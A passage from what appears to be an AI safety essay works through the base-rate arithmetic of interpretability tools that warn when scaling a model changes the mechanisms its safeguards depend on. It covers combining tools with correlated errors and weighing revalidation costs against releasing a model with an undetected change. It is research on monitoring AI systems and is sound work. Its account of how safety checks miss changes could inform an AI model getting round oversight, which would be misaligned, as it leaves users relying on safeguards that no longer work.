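Even a fairly good tool would produce mostly false alarms if changes of mechanism were rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of scale-ups change a mechanism that matters, and that a tool detects 80% of these changes but also raises a false alarm in 20% of the other cases. In 1,000 scale-ups, it would give 80 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so only about 31% of its warnings would be correct.

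The tool is still informative. A warning raises the probability of a change from 10% to 31%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 2.7%, because 20 of the 740 cases without a warning are missed changes. These results depend heavily on the base rate. If 30% of scale-ups changed the mechanism, 63% of warnings would be correct. There are no reliable estimates of the base rate or of either error rate for real scale-ups.

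A second tool with the same error rates helps if its errors are independent of the first one's.

| Rule for acting | Changes detected, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool warns | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Both independent tools warn | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Either independent tool warns | 96 | 324 | 23% |
| Both warn, but half of each tool's false alarms have a shared cause | 64 | 100 | 39% |

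In the last row, 90 unchanged cases trigger false alarms in both tools at once. In the other 810, each tool independently raises 90 more false alarms, and about 10 cases get one from both. The second tool therefore adds much less than it seems to. For example, uneven duplication of neurons can trigger false alarms in both CKA and activation swaps, so one harmless difference could produce two warnings.

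Tools can also miss the same changes, as in the earlier example of colour and shape. If two tools missed the same 20 changes, acting when either warned would detect 80 changes instead of 96, so it is better to combine tools that use different inputs and kinds of evidence, such as a crosscoder and ablation. Learning coefficients would add another kind, but the evidence for them is still mostly retrospective.

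### What each error costs

A false alarm takes up the developer's time and computing power and may delay a release. A missed change leaves users relying on a safeguard that may no longer work. Suppose that R is the loss from validating the safeguards again, that M is the loss from releasing a model with an undetected change, and that validation always prevents the second loss. With the single tool above, validating after a warning is worthwhile if M is more than 260/80 = 3.25 times R. Without a warning, it is worthwhile only if M is more than 740/20 = 37 times R.

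The tool therefore affects the decision only when M is between about 3 and 37 times R. Below that range, the developer shouldn't check even after a warning, and above it, the developer should check every model whether or not the tool warns. For quick checks, such as testing an activation probe on new examples, the ratio will often be above the range, so it makes sense to run them for every new model. Warnings are more useful for deciding whether to take disruptive measures, such as holding back a release for months.

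People who disagree about deployment are partly disagreeing about the size of these losses and about who should have to justify a decision. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, read the company's 2025 page as favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, a warning with a 31% chance of being right would not stop a release, and neither would two independent warnings that together have a 64% chance. MIRI's response to OpenAI puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the possible damage is human extinction, M is so much larger than R that even a 2.7% chance of a missed change would be too high.

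The developer also bears most of R, while other people bear much of M. A developer that counts only its own share of each will therefore tend to set the warning threshold too high.
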